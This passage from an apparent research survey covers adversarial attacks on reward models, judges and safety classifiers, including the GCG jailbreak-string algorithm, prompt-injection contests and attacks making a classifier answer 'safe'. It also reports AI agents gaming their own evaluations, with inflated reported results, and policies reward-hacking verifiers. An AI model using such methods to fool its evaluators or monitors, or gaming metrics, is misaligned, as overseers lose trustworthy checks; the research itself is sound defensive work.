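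The filter is strict because small disagreements between reward models are almost unrelated to quality. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the verdict of a larger model that stood in for human judgement. It was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses, where disagreements were much larger. So model disagreement can replace human labels only when it is extreme. For the same reason, the common alternative of subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the reward while training a policy would mainly add noise, because most of the policy's responses would be ordinary.

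Each attack that passes the filter becomes the losing response in a new preference pair. The winner is an ordinary response from the starting model to the same prompt, chosen from those the target scored above average. Suppose the prompt asks for a soup recipe. The starting model writes a recipe, which the target scores at 0.3, and the attacker only repeats the request, which the target scores at 0.5. Training on the pair teaches the reward model to score the recipe above the repeated request.

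Nobody checks that the attack is actually worse. If the comparison model scored a good response too low, the new pair trains the target to penalise that response. The method therefore depends on how often people would agree with the assumed labels.

### What the attacker found

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the method in a synthetic setting where they could compute the correct verdict on every response. They treated the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct and used it to relabel a set of preference pairs. They then trained two smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the order of the data, and used one as the target and the other as the comparison model. An attack response succeeded if the target scored it above another response and the large model scored it below that response.

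Adv-RM succeeded on more than 99% of the 128 prompts. A policy trained on the target's score for three times the optimal training time succeeded on about 8%, and its responses were often still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. Replacing words with synonyms, a method designed for older classifiers, succeeded on about 10%. Rewriting responses in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, never succeeded. These last two methods make small changes to an existing response, and the target and the large model usually reacted to them the same way.

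The researchers then attacked three of the strongest public reward models of the time. The table shows how often people agreed that an attack had succeeded, based on 50 samples for each method.

| Target | Adv-RM | Overtrained policy | Synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

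With so few samples, the difference between 83% and 79% means little, but the advantage over the other methods is clear. The attacker had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than any of its targets. It didn't need to be better than they were at judging responses, because it got feedback from two reward models on which attempts were working.

Language-model judges mostly agreed with people about these attacks. The wide disagreement described earlier, in which one judge confirmed only 24% of attacks, occurred with the Llama-Nemotron target. For the other two targets, the share of attacks that each judge confirmed was within about 3 percentage points of the share that people confirmed.

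Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron could fail to penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4 overrated responses without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly between the Skywork model and either Nemotron model, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

Any reader would notice these crude failures. That makes the assumed labels more reliable, since a response with no punctuation is very likely to be worse than an ordinary one. But it also suggests that the attacker finds few subtler errors, where a response seems good but isn't. The reward encourages crude failures because the easiest way to get an extremely low score from the comparison model is to write something obviously bad.

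### What retraining achieved

The researchers trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, attacked them, and retrained them, but didn't retrain the three large models. Policies trained against the retrained Adv-RM reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones.

In the synthetic setting, however, the best policy from Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best from ordinary training. The main benefit was that the policy didn't get worse with further training. This would be much more useful to a developer who can't see the true quality of the policy's responses, and so can't tell exactly when to stop.

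Retraining barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The overall score rose from 83.3 to 84.0. The score for difficult conversations rose from 61.2 to 64.0, while the score for ordinary ones fell from 97.2 to 96.1.

Adversarial training tripled the total computing time, and a method called RRM also did well with much less computation. RRM adds pairs in which the losing response was written for a different prompt, so it requires no attacker. Policies trained with Adv-RM were still more stable, and a developer could use both methods. Comparing Adv-RM with RRM is more useful than comparing it with ordinary training when deciding whether an attacker is worth the extra computation, since ordinary training is not the only alternative.

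### Errors that both models share

In the first row of the table of invented scores, both models give the response a high score, and the attacker's reward is −7. The response might be good, or it might be bad and both models overrate it. The attacker gets the same reward in either case, so it learns to avoid the errors that the models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Suppose the target reward model has ten kinds of failure and the comparison model shares six of them. The attacker can find at most the other four. Once the developer has retrained the target on those four, the attacks stop working, just as they would if no failures remained. Adv-RM's attacks stopped working after two rounds, but we can't tell from this result alone how many shared errors were left.

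The number of shared errors depends on how the models were made. Two reward models trained on the same labels in a different order will probably share any error that comes from the labels. If the labellers tended to prefer flattering answers, both models likely will too. A comparison model from another developer, trained on other data, should share fewer errors. Bukharin and colleagues used such a model, Llama-Nemotron, for attacks on Skywork.

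The comparison model can also be wrong by itself, so an attacker searching for extreme disagreement will find responses that the comparison model underrates as well as responses that the target overrates. When people checked Adv-RM's attacks on the two Nemotron models, about a fifth were not confirmed as failures.

A panel of strong models should make both kinds of error less common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a panel to check policies trained on the verdicts of language-model judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The policy trained on the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the policy trained on the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training. Throughout training, however, the panel rejected some of the credit that the stronger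 judge gave. Those rejected verdicts could be used to train the judge, but they would not include mistakes that most of the panel also made.

### Knowing the label in advance

In their REFORM method, Pathmanathan and Huang swap the winner and loser in every preference pair and train a language model on the swapped pairs. This model learns to write the kind of response that people rejected, so its responses can be labelled bad in advance, without a comparison model.

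The target then guides this bad writer toward responses that it overrates. At each step, the writer proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the method chooses the token v that maximises

r(x, y, v) + α log π⁻(v | x, y)

where y is the response so far, r is the target's score with v added, π⁻ is the probability that the bad writer gives to v, and α controls how much fluency counts.

Suppose α is 0.5 and there are three candidates. The first has a score of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5, for a total of −0.15. The second has a score of 0.9 and a probability of 0.2, for a total of 0.10. The third has the highest score, 1.1, but a probability of only 0.01, which lowers its total to −1.20. The method chooses the second, which raises the target's score without producing nonsense.

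The same procedure can run in reverse. A writer trained on the normal preferences produces good responses, and the search steers it toward ones the target scores too low.

REFORM needs no reinforcement learning, but the target has to score every candidate token. With ten candidates per token, a 200-token response requires 2,000 scores. These scores are also approximate, because the target was trained to score complete responses rather than fragments.

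Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to the 5% of training pairs on which the target had the lowest loss, since earlier work suggested that such pairs have the most influence. They added the altered responses that the target ranked wrongly to the training set, which grew by about 10%. The retrained reward models generally lost less accuracy when responses contained padding, misspellings or repeated harmful phrases, but did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by 3 and 9 of the 512 test examples.

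REFORM's advantage was in finding good responses with low scores. It did only about as well as random changes or prompting a large model for variations at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the ones a policy can exploit. The labels are also uncertain. The original reward model matched people's preferences on only 63% of test pairs from one dataset, so those preferences were either inconsistent or hard to learn, and a model trained to write responses using the reversed preferences will sometimes write a good one. The researchers suggest having people label the new examples before training on them.

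Another way to know the label is to start with a response of known quality and make a change with a predictable effect. *reWordBench* (2025), by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, uses transformations defined by hand to make tests of reward models harder. It also suggests training reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, similarly tests its automatic verifier with changes to correct actions that should either keep them correct or make them wrong.

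Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of change, including paraphrasing. In some attacks, they edited a rejected response until the reward model scored it above the preferred one. In another, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response, and any rise in the score counted as a failure. During training, they mostly penalised the reward model whenever an altered response y′ outscored the original y:

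penalty = w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

where w is the weight of the penalty. If the original scores 1.0 and the altered version 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered version scores below 1.0, there is no penalty. For paraphrases, the training instead pushed the two scores to be equal.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against reward models with 3 billion parameters. The combined training used simple edits, inserted sentences and two gradient-based methods.

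| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on inserted sentences | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as misspelled or repeated words | 93.3% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 62.7% |
| Plausible replacement words | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 2.23% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training on paraphrases hardly helped, perhaps because honest paraphrases aren't written to exploit the reward model. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated failures of that kind but gave much less protection against edits. The attacks that edited responses could take up to 512 steps and try 256 changes at each, which partly explains their high success rates. Combined training also made the attacks slower, raising the average number of simple edits needed from 98 to 276 and the average number of replacement words from 49 to 83.

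Tamber and colleagues argue that their definition of failure makes a judge unnecessary, since a rejected response should never outscore the preferred one. Their argument is reasonable when the changes are misspellings. But if a response was rejected because of one wrong number, replacing that number could make the response right, and a higher score would then be correct. So the 97% success rate for replacement words may include some changes that improved the response.

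The hardened reward models produced somewhat better policies. When a language model judged the comparisons, 8-billion-parameter policies trained against the hardened models won about 46% of the time, lost between 39% and 43%, and tied the rest. They also drifted less from their starting model. These gains are statistically significant. Making the changes for training is also far simpler than training an attacker.

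If everything the attacker submits is nonsense, no one has to judge whether a high score is deserved. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on the target's score alone and scrambled its responses before the target scored them. The target was a reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first on RewardBench 2. With one kind of scrambling, all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, and with another, 97.6% did. Random tokens never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the attacker had found particular patterns that the reward model overrated.

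The labels in this experiment are about as certain as labels can be, but the failures may have little in common with those a policy would find. A policy that starts out writing fluent text and is penalized for drifting from it is unlikely to produce these patterns. A developer could also reject most of them with a simple check for readable language.

### When a program can check the answer

Mathematics and programming often allow a better solution, because a program can compare a response with a known answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used this approach in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) to train a verifier adversarially on problems such as school mathematics. The verifier learns from ground-truth labels, so the attacker gains nothing from a correct solution that looks suspicious. This approach doesn't work for most chatbot requests, because they have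 no answer key.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied the idea to individual steps of a solution. Their attacker takes a correct step and changes it, and a process reward model then judges whether the result is correct. An automatic check compares the altered step with the reference solution, looking at its numbers, its terms and the order of its operations. The attacker's reward depends on both verdicts:

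| Altered step | Reward model accepts it | Reward model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Still correct | −1 | −1 |

This removes the incentive that spoiled Redwood's attempt. The attacker loses a point if the reward model marks a correct step as wrong.

The attacker and the reward model both had 8 billion parameters and took turns training, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's training examples were correct steps. The other half were wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the attacker, so that the reward model wouldn't forget old attacks. The attacker's errors became subtler over time. On a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a simple average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

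Juneja and colleagues then used the adversarial reward model to guide four language models through mathematics problems. They report an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival reward model, but a plain average of the individual scores gives about 2.3 points. On new problems from the dataset used for training, the adversarial reward model was no better than the rival with any of the four language models. All the gain came from other sets of problems, where training on a wider range of errors should help most.

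The difference was larger when the reward model was used to train a policy. A 12-billion-parameter language model trained with the adversarial reward model solved 86.8% of problems from the familiar dataset. It solved 83.0% when trained with the rival reward model and 80.0% when rewarded only for correct final answers. On a harder set of entrance-exam problems, the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. The policy therefore did not simply learn to exploit the adversarial reward model.

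Automatic checks can also have flaws, especially if they include a language model. The verifier for *Gaia2* used one to judge parts of an agent's actions. During training, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept bad results. Here the policy being trained acted as the attacker. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a check on style, but only after it had spoiled a training run.

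*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested such flaws by making seven flawed versions of an exact verifier, each with an error at one stage. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each version and also scored every response with the exact verifier, so they could see when the two scores diverged. Policies exploited two quite different verifiers that were too optimistic. Training on one lowered the true reward in every repetition, though not always significantly, and training on the other did more damage. These results support training attackers specifically to find false acceptances, as Adv-RM does.

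Even with a reliable check, an evaluator learns only from the errors its attacker can produce. Juneja and colleagues found that their reward model often failed to catch solutions that used a theorem where it didn't apply. In one, the solver applied a test for alternating series to a series that didn't alternate, and the reward model accepted the step. The researchers suspect that the attacker was too small to invent such errors. In a separate experiment, enlarging the attacker from 8 to 13 billion parameters improved results more than enlarging the reward model by the same amount.

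## What does gradient-based search add?

People in the injury-classifier project used gradients as hints about which words to edit. A program that has the evaluator's weights can also use gradients to run the whole search, with no person or language model writing anything.

### Why images are easier to attack than text

Gradients made image classifiers very easy to attack. An image is a list of pixel brightness values, and an attacker can change each one by as little as she likes. She uses the gradient to move every value slightly in the direction that raises the score, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

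These tiny changes add up. Suppose a picture has 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and the score changes at an average rate of 0.01 per unit of change in a number. Moving every number by 0.001 in the right direction raises the score by about 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.5. That could easily change the verdict, but no person would notice the difference. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple algorithms of this kind broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could.

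Text can't be changed in such small steps. A writer can replace "good" with "fine" or "bad", but can't make the word 1% less positive. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) points out that no systematic method guarantees that an edit to a text will increase the model's error.

The obvious workaround is to adjust the embeddings freely, as if they were pixels, and then replace each one with the nearest real token. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tried this on a classifier that estimates the probability that an AI agent has gamed its task. The adjusted embeddings reached the desired score, but the tokens that replaced them did not and were close to gibberish.

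### Estimating the effect of a swap

A better method uses the gradient only to compare real tokens. Suppose a position in the text holds token a, with embedding e_a, and the attacker is considering token b, with embedding e_b. If g is the gradient of the score f with respect to the embedding at that position, then

f(after the swap) − f(before) ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Running the model forward and backward once gives g for every position, so the attacker can estimate the effect of every single swap without running the model again. The saliency maps in the injury-classifier project used only the size of g, but this formula also uses its direction, so it can rank replacements.

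In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers instead of thousands. The current word has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), the gradient is (2, −1), and the reward model's score is 0.30.

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from current word | Estimated change | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby word | (1.2, 0.3) | (0.2, −0.2) | 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.2) = +0.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
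| Distant word | (2.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.5) | 2 × 1.0 + (−1) × 0.5 = +1.5 | 1.80 | 0.10 |

The estimate ranks the distant word first, but using that word would lower the score. The gradient gives the slope at the current word, and the slope may change a lot between there and the distant word. The attacker therefore has to run the model on the most promising candidates and keep the one with the best true score. Recent versions still estimate first and then check. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it, then checks each candidate on the real model.

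Checking swaps makes a large difference. A search that did so could bring the score close to 0 or 1 on the classifier that had resisted adjusted embeddings. In one case, a single swap raised the estimated probability of gaming from 0.003 to 0.877.

### From changed letters to added strings

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to change individual letters in news stories and mislead a classifier that sorted the stories into four topics. The search kept the ten most promising partly edited versions at each step. For more than 90% of stories, it made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong topic. People still understood the edited stories, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

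Changing whole words was much harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct answer too. The researchers allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, changing one or two words made a film-review classifier misclassify only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

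Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, avoided this problem by adding a string after the original text and leaving the text itself unchanged. They searched for a string that would make a chatbot start its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. The same search works on an evaluator if the attacker maximises its score instead. If she adds the string to a bad response, the response will almost certainly still be bad, so its label is much more likely to be correct than after a rewrite.

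Their algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), works as follows:

1. Add 20 arbitrary tokens to the text.
2. Compute the gradient, and for each of the 20 positions list the 256 replacements with the best estimates. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Choose 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each.
4. Make the swap with the best true result, then return to step 2.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps of 512 evaluations each to produce a single 20-token string, for a total of 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient computations. The search would be far slower without the gradient, because checking every possible swap would take 640,000 evaluations per step for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary.

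In tests on Vicuna, a small chatbot from 2023, GCG made the model produce an exact harmful text in 88% of cases. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, did so in 25% with the same number of evaluations per step. The main difference was that AutoPrompt chose one token position in advance at each step, while GCG considered swaps at all positions. Two methods that optimised continuous values instead of tokens never succeeded.

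One string can also work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a string on 25 requests at once, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 chat. A single search can therefore produce many successes, but a developer who adds those 84 successes to a training set is adding 84 examples of the same attack.

Long searches also overfit. The strings' success against other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while their success against the models under attack kept improving. A string tuned this closely to one version of an evaluator may stop working after any retraining, even if the underlying weakness remains.

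### What an evaluator learns from unreadable text

Strings from gradient search are usually unreadable. A common measure of this is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each point. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 100 for strings that a policy might plausibly write, and a million to 100 million for strings from gradient-based attacks. A model has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing a particular five-token string with a perplexity of 10, and a 1 in 10³⁰ chance if the perplexity is a million. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes, so a policy is very unlikely to discover a string with such high perplexity.

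If every strange string in the training data appears with a harmful output, a safety classifier may learn only to reject strange text, as Ziegler suspected the injury classifier had. A developer could also add similar strings to harmless outputs, so that strangeness no longer predicts the label.

A reward model is different because it should give unreadable responses low scores. A high score for one is a real failure, and learning to penalise strange text is part of the correct solution. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked with scrambled text had already partly learned to do this. It gave random tokens an average score of −3.4 and GPT-5's answers 17.5, but it gave the attacker's best kind of gibberish 43.8. Random gibberish already scored low, so training on it would probably not have fixed the problem. The attacker found these patterns from scores alone, so a developer doesn't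 need gradients to collect such failures.

Li and colleagues searched without gradients to find failures that a policy might plausibly write. They tested language-model judges that decide whether a solution is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The search builds strings of up to seven tokens, choosing from those to which the judge assigns high probability at each point, and keeps the strings that change the verdict from "no" to "yes". One judge accepted between 50% and 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset, when the whole response was replaced with one ordinary word and a comma. The strings worked less well when the researchers added them to complete but incorrect solutions. The most vulnerable judge accepted 58% of these on average, and several others accepted no more than 23%.

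Li and colleagues also trained judges on the strings. After training on a random sample, one judge still accepted 32% of wrong responses in a test with strings found on other models. Using a more varied sample from the same collection, drawn evenly from nine types of string, reduced this to 10%. For another judge, the two sampling methods worked equally well.

They then used that other judge to train policies. Before the judge was hardened, policies learned to exploit it in 5 of 10 runs on one set of mathematics problems and 3 of 10 on another, but none did afterwards. This is better evidence that the data is useful than a drop in the original attack's success rate, because the policies had to find their own exploits.

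When a gradient search fails to find inputs that fool an evaluator, that is weak evidence that the evaluator is safe. Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to mathematics problems and searched for 100 tokens that would raise the solutions' scores from a process reward model. They gave every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position, adjusted the weights using gradients, and gradually narrowed each position to a single token. They then tested the resulting strings on eight solutions to other problems.

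| Process reward model | Original eight, before | Original eight, after | Other eight, before | Other eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The strings that fooled the smallest model were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore", which suggests that the model was rewarding the appearance of an argument. The Qwen model seems robust in this test, but the same model gave a policy the maximum score for a stock sentence with no mathematics in it. It scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Adding tokens to a flawed solution leaves the flawed step in place, whereas the policy could leave out the steps altogether.

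The search may also have been weak. On the Qwen model, it ended with a lower score than the solutions had without added tokens, so it had not found the best available string. With only eight solutions in each group, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

### Fixed attacks and attacks inside the training loop

A developer can collect attacks once and train on them, or run a new search against the current model throughout training. Madry and colleagues made the second approach standard for images in 2018. It solves

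min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the model's weights, x an input, y its correct label, L the model's error, and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner search finds the change δ that does the most damage to the current model, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. With a fixed set of attacks, the developer solves the inner problem once, for a model that no longer exists after the first update.

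According to Nasr and colleagues, only searching for attacks during training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of change used in the search. They found that language models trained on fixed attacks did badly when the attacks adapted. Reportedly, only 2% of a standard set of prompt injections had succeeded against one model, but a search designed for that model succeeded 96% of the time.

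Nasr and colleagues tested four evaluators that screen text for prompt injections, at least three of which had been trained on known attacks. A language model repeatedly rewrote each injection, using the evaluator's confidence as feedback. The injections succeeded more than 90% of the time against three evaluators and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages, so an evaluator strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless texts.

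Searching for failure cases during training takes a lot of computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues made it practical by computing one gradient for each story and changing up to 20% of its letters at once, without checking the true effect of the changes. They compared this with two methods that need less computation, then attacked each classifier with their full search.

| Added to the training | Errors on ordinary stories | Attacks that succeeded |
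|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| Random letter changes | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| Changes to embeddings, chosen by gradient | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| Letter changes, chosen by gradient | 7.7% | 69.3% |

Choosing the letters by gradient helped far more than choosing them at random, and it slightly reduced errors on ordinary stories. But more than two thirds of attacks still succeeded. The researchers think this is mainly because the full search is stronger than the quick one used in training. An attack fast enough to run at every training step will usually be weaker than one run for hours.

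GCG is far too slow to run in full inside the training loop. A full run takes 256,000 evaluations per example, so one pass through 10,000 training examples would take 2.56 billion evaluations.

### Changing embeddings and activations instead of words

A developer can avoid the search for words by attacking the numbers inside the model. An early part of the model, f, turns the text x into activations, which are the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer. The rest of the model, g, turns those activations into a verdict. Latent adversarial training solves

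min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

Here δ is a change to the activations, and ε limits its size. Since activations vary continuously, the attack is as easy as for images. When f only looks up the embeddings, this matches the training in the third row of the table above.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical training recipe for a chatbot. For each batch of examples, the attack takes 16 gradient steps to find changes to the embeddings and three deeper layers that make a harmful reply more likely than a harmless one. Training then adjusts the chatbot to prefer the harmless reply despite those changes. This process repeats for 500 training steps. A gradient step takes more compute than an evaluation, but 16 gradient steps take far less than 256,000 evaluations.

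*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, which push the model toward a particular bad output, from untargeted ones, which only push it away from the right output. Untargeted attacks are meant for failures that the developer can't foresee. The two kinds are the same for an evaluator with only two verdicts, because the only wrong output is the other verdict.

Researchers have several reasons for attacking deeper layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that language models can be very sensitive to changes there. It tests latent adversarial training on classifiers and text generators with up to 7 billion parameters. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that deeper layers represent ideas more abstractly, so training there may have a more lasting effect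 than training on altered text. It trains a model to keep rejecting statements that express undesirable traits while the attack pushes the model to agree.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) makes random changes to selected layers instead of searching for harmful changes, and trains for only 20 steps. It then blends the new weights with the original ones to limit the loss of general ability.

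The experiment on news stories gives the most direct comparison between attacking a model's internal numbers and attacking its text. Training on altered embeddings reduced the success rate of real attacks by about 11 percentage points, while training on altered letters reduced it by 29. The classifier was tiny by today's standards and read letters rather than tokens, so the gap may be different for a modern evaluator. But there is a general reason to expect a gap, because most combinations of activations don't correspond to any text, so some of the training goes into resisting attacks that nobody could write.

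The labels are also uncertain. The method assumes that a small change to the activations leaves the correct verdict unchanged, but a change in a particular direction might turn the model's representation of a stabbing into that of a greeting. A different verdict would then be correct, and training would penalize the model for giving it. Nobody can read the altered activations to check. The only safeguard is to keep ε small, which also weakens the attack.

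For the same reason, latent training doesn't produce failure cases that a developer could study. A developer reading successful text attacks may notice, for example, that a reward model overrates confident answers, but would need further work to learn anything similar from altered activations.

### Are gradient attacks reliable yet?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" because the number of possible prompts is enormous and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They generally recommended methods that work directly with text. Gradient search sometimes works well, though. Their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one defence, where reinforcement learning reached 98%.

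*Claudini* (2026) describes the strongest challenge to this judgement. The researchers gave AI agents the code for more than 30 existing attacks and told them to write a better search algorithm. An agent proposed an algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget, studied the result and tried again, for about 100 rounds. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI that reasons about a message before labelling it safe or unsafe. The attack added 30 tokens to a harmful request, aimed at making the classifier skip its reasoning and answer "safe". The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, using about 1/300 of the computation allowed in the final test. On 40 new requests, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the agent's best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded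 75% and 80%.

In another experiment, agents developed attack algorithms by practising on three small models, which they tried to make produce random sequences of tokens. The researchers then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The algorithms had never been tuned on this model or on prompt injection, but the best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best existing method succeeded on 82% after extensive tuning. The attack only had to make the model output a particular word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful task.

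These results overturn part of the 2025 judgement. For someone with the model's weights and a large computing budget, gradient search can now be very reliable, even against a model hardened by adversarial training. Some of the earlier unreliability apparently came from poor tuning, since the agents mostly combined and adjusted published ideas. They did much worse when they started with only GCG instead of the full collection.

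However, the new algorithms were not designed to produce natural text, so they are more useful for testing whether an evaluator can be broken than for showing how a policy would break it. Each attack on the safety classifier was also allowed up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, far too many to run for every example in a training loop.

The agents sometimes gamed their own evaluation too. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began lengthening the string beyond the limit, trying many random seeds, and starting each search from the best string so far. Its reported results improved greatly, but the changes didn't help on new requests.

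## Which source finds more, at what cost, and what does each miss?

People did better than an automated search in one large comparison from 2025, and worse than automated attackers in another. Both mainly involved attacks on chatbots and AI agents rather than evaluators, and newer models have replaced most of the targets. The disagreement is still useful because it comes largely from how the researchers counted attackers.

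### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues ran automated attacks and also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents with prompt injections. On 29 scenarios, they could compare the contestants with an automated search in which a language model kept revising its earlier attempts. Each scenario combined a task, a defence and a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

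The search broke 69% of the 29 scenarios within 800 queries to the target. Every scenario was broken by at least one person, but only three people attempted all of them. The best of the three broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. With so few scenarios, the gap between 69% and 75% is about two scenarios.

The 100% figure treats all the contestants as a single attacker, although up to several hundred people worked on each scenario. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The search ran once per scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, at least one of four runs would succeed with probability 1 − 0.31⁴, or 99.1%.

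Nasr and colleagues think that running the search several times would help significantly, because results varied a lot from one run to the next. More runs would help much less if the search had almost no chance on the nine scenarios it failed to break. Longer runs look less promising, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. In the paper's wider tests, the search typically needed 13 to 110 queries to find its first success, depending on the target, excluding scenarios where it never succeeded.

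The researchers say that, at a glance, every strategy they saw in the search's attacks had a precedent in published research or online. They don't report looking for new strategies among the contestants' attacks in the same way, so this impression doesn't show that people were more inventive.

Contestants had little reason to look for varied attacks, because the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and scored each success at 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The contest shows that people could break every scenario, but not how many different attacks they would have found if they had been paid for variety.

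The share of submissions that succeeded is no better as a measure of people's ability. On one task against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with a defence called Spotlighting. The difference probably reflects who was trying and how often they resubmitted something that worked, since the defence is unlikely to have made the agent so much easier to attack.

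### Automation on a hacking platform

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) report the opposite ranking in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking systems built on language models. In most of its 30 challenges, the user tries to extract a hidden string or make the system do something it should refuse.

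Among users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge, 69.5% eventually solved it, compared with 47.6% of users who did everything by hand. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

Automation was ahead on 25 of the 30 challenges. The table groups 20 of them by task and gives the lowest and highest rates in each group.

| Task | Challenges | Solved by hand | Solved with automation | Automation ahead |
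|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a secret from the model's instructions | 6 | 43–71% | 50–100% | 5 of 6 |
| Make the model write a set phrase | 4 | 52–95% | 72–100% | 4 of 4 |
| Extract a secret despite a limit on output length | 3 | 9–75% | 0–88% | 1 of 3 |
| Extract protected knowledge | 2 | 21–33% | 27–50% | 1 of 2 |
| Reach protected records in a database | 2 | 0–41% | 25–50% | 1 of 2 |
| Make an agent run forbidden commands | 3 | 4–8% | 6–75% | 3 of 3 |

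Some of these rates are based on very few people. On the database challenge where automation did worse, about four users automated anything, and one succeeded. The overall advantage is more reliable than any single row because it is based on 347 cases in which a user automated an attack.

However, users chose whether to automate. Someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more about such attacks than the average user, and 41% of all users never solved a challenge. Comparing people on the same challenge controls for difficulty but not for skill. A related problem, which Mulla and colleagues discuss, is that people rarely automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes.

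Persistence also helped determine which sessions counted as automated. The researchers first labeled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of 10 or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then refined the labels, partly using the number of requests. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. A user who quit after three attempts therefore lowered the manual success rate, and some of automation's advantage may come from persistence.

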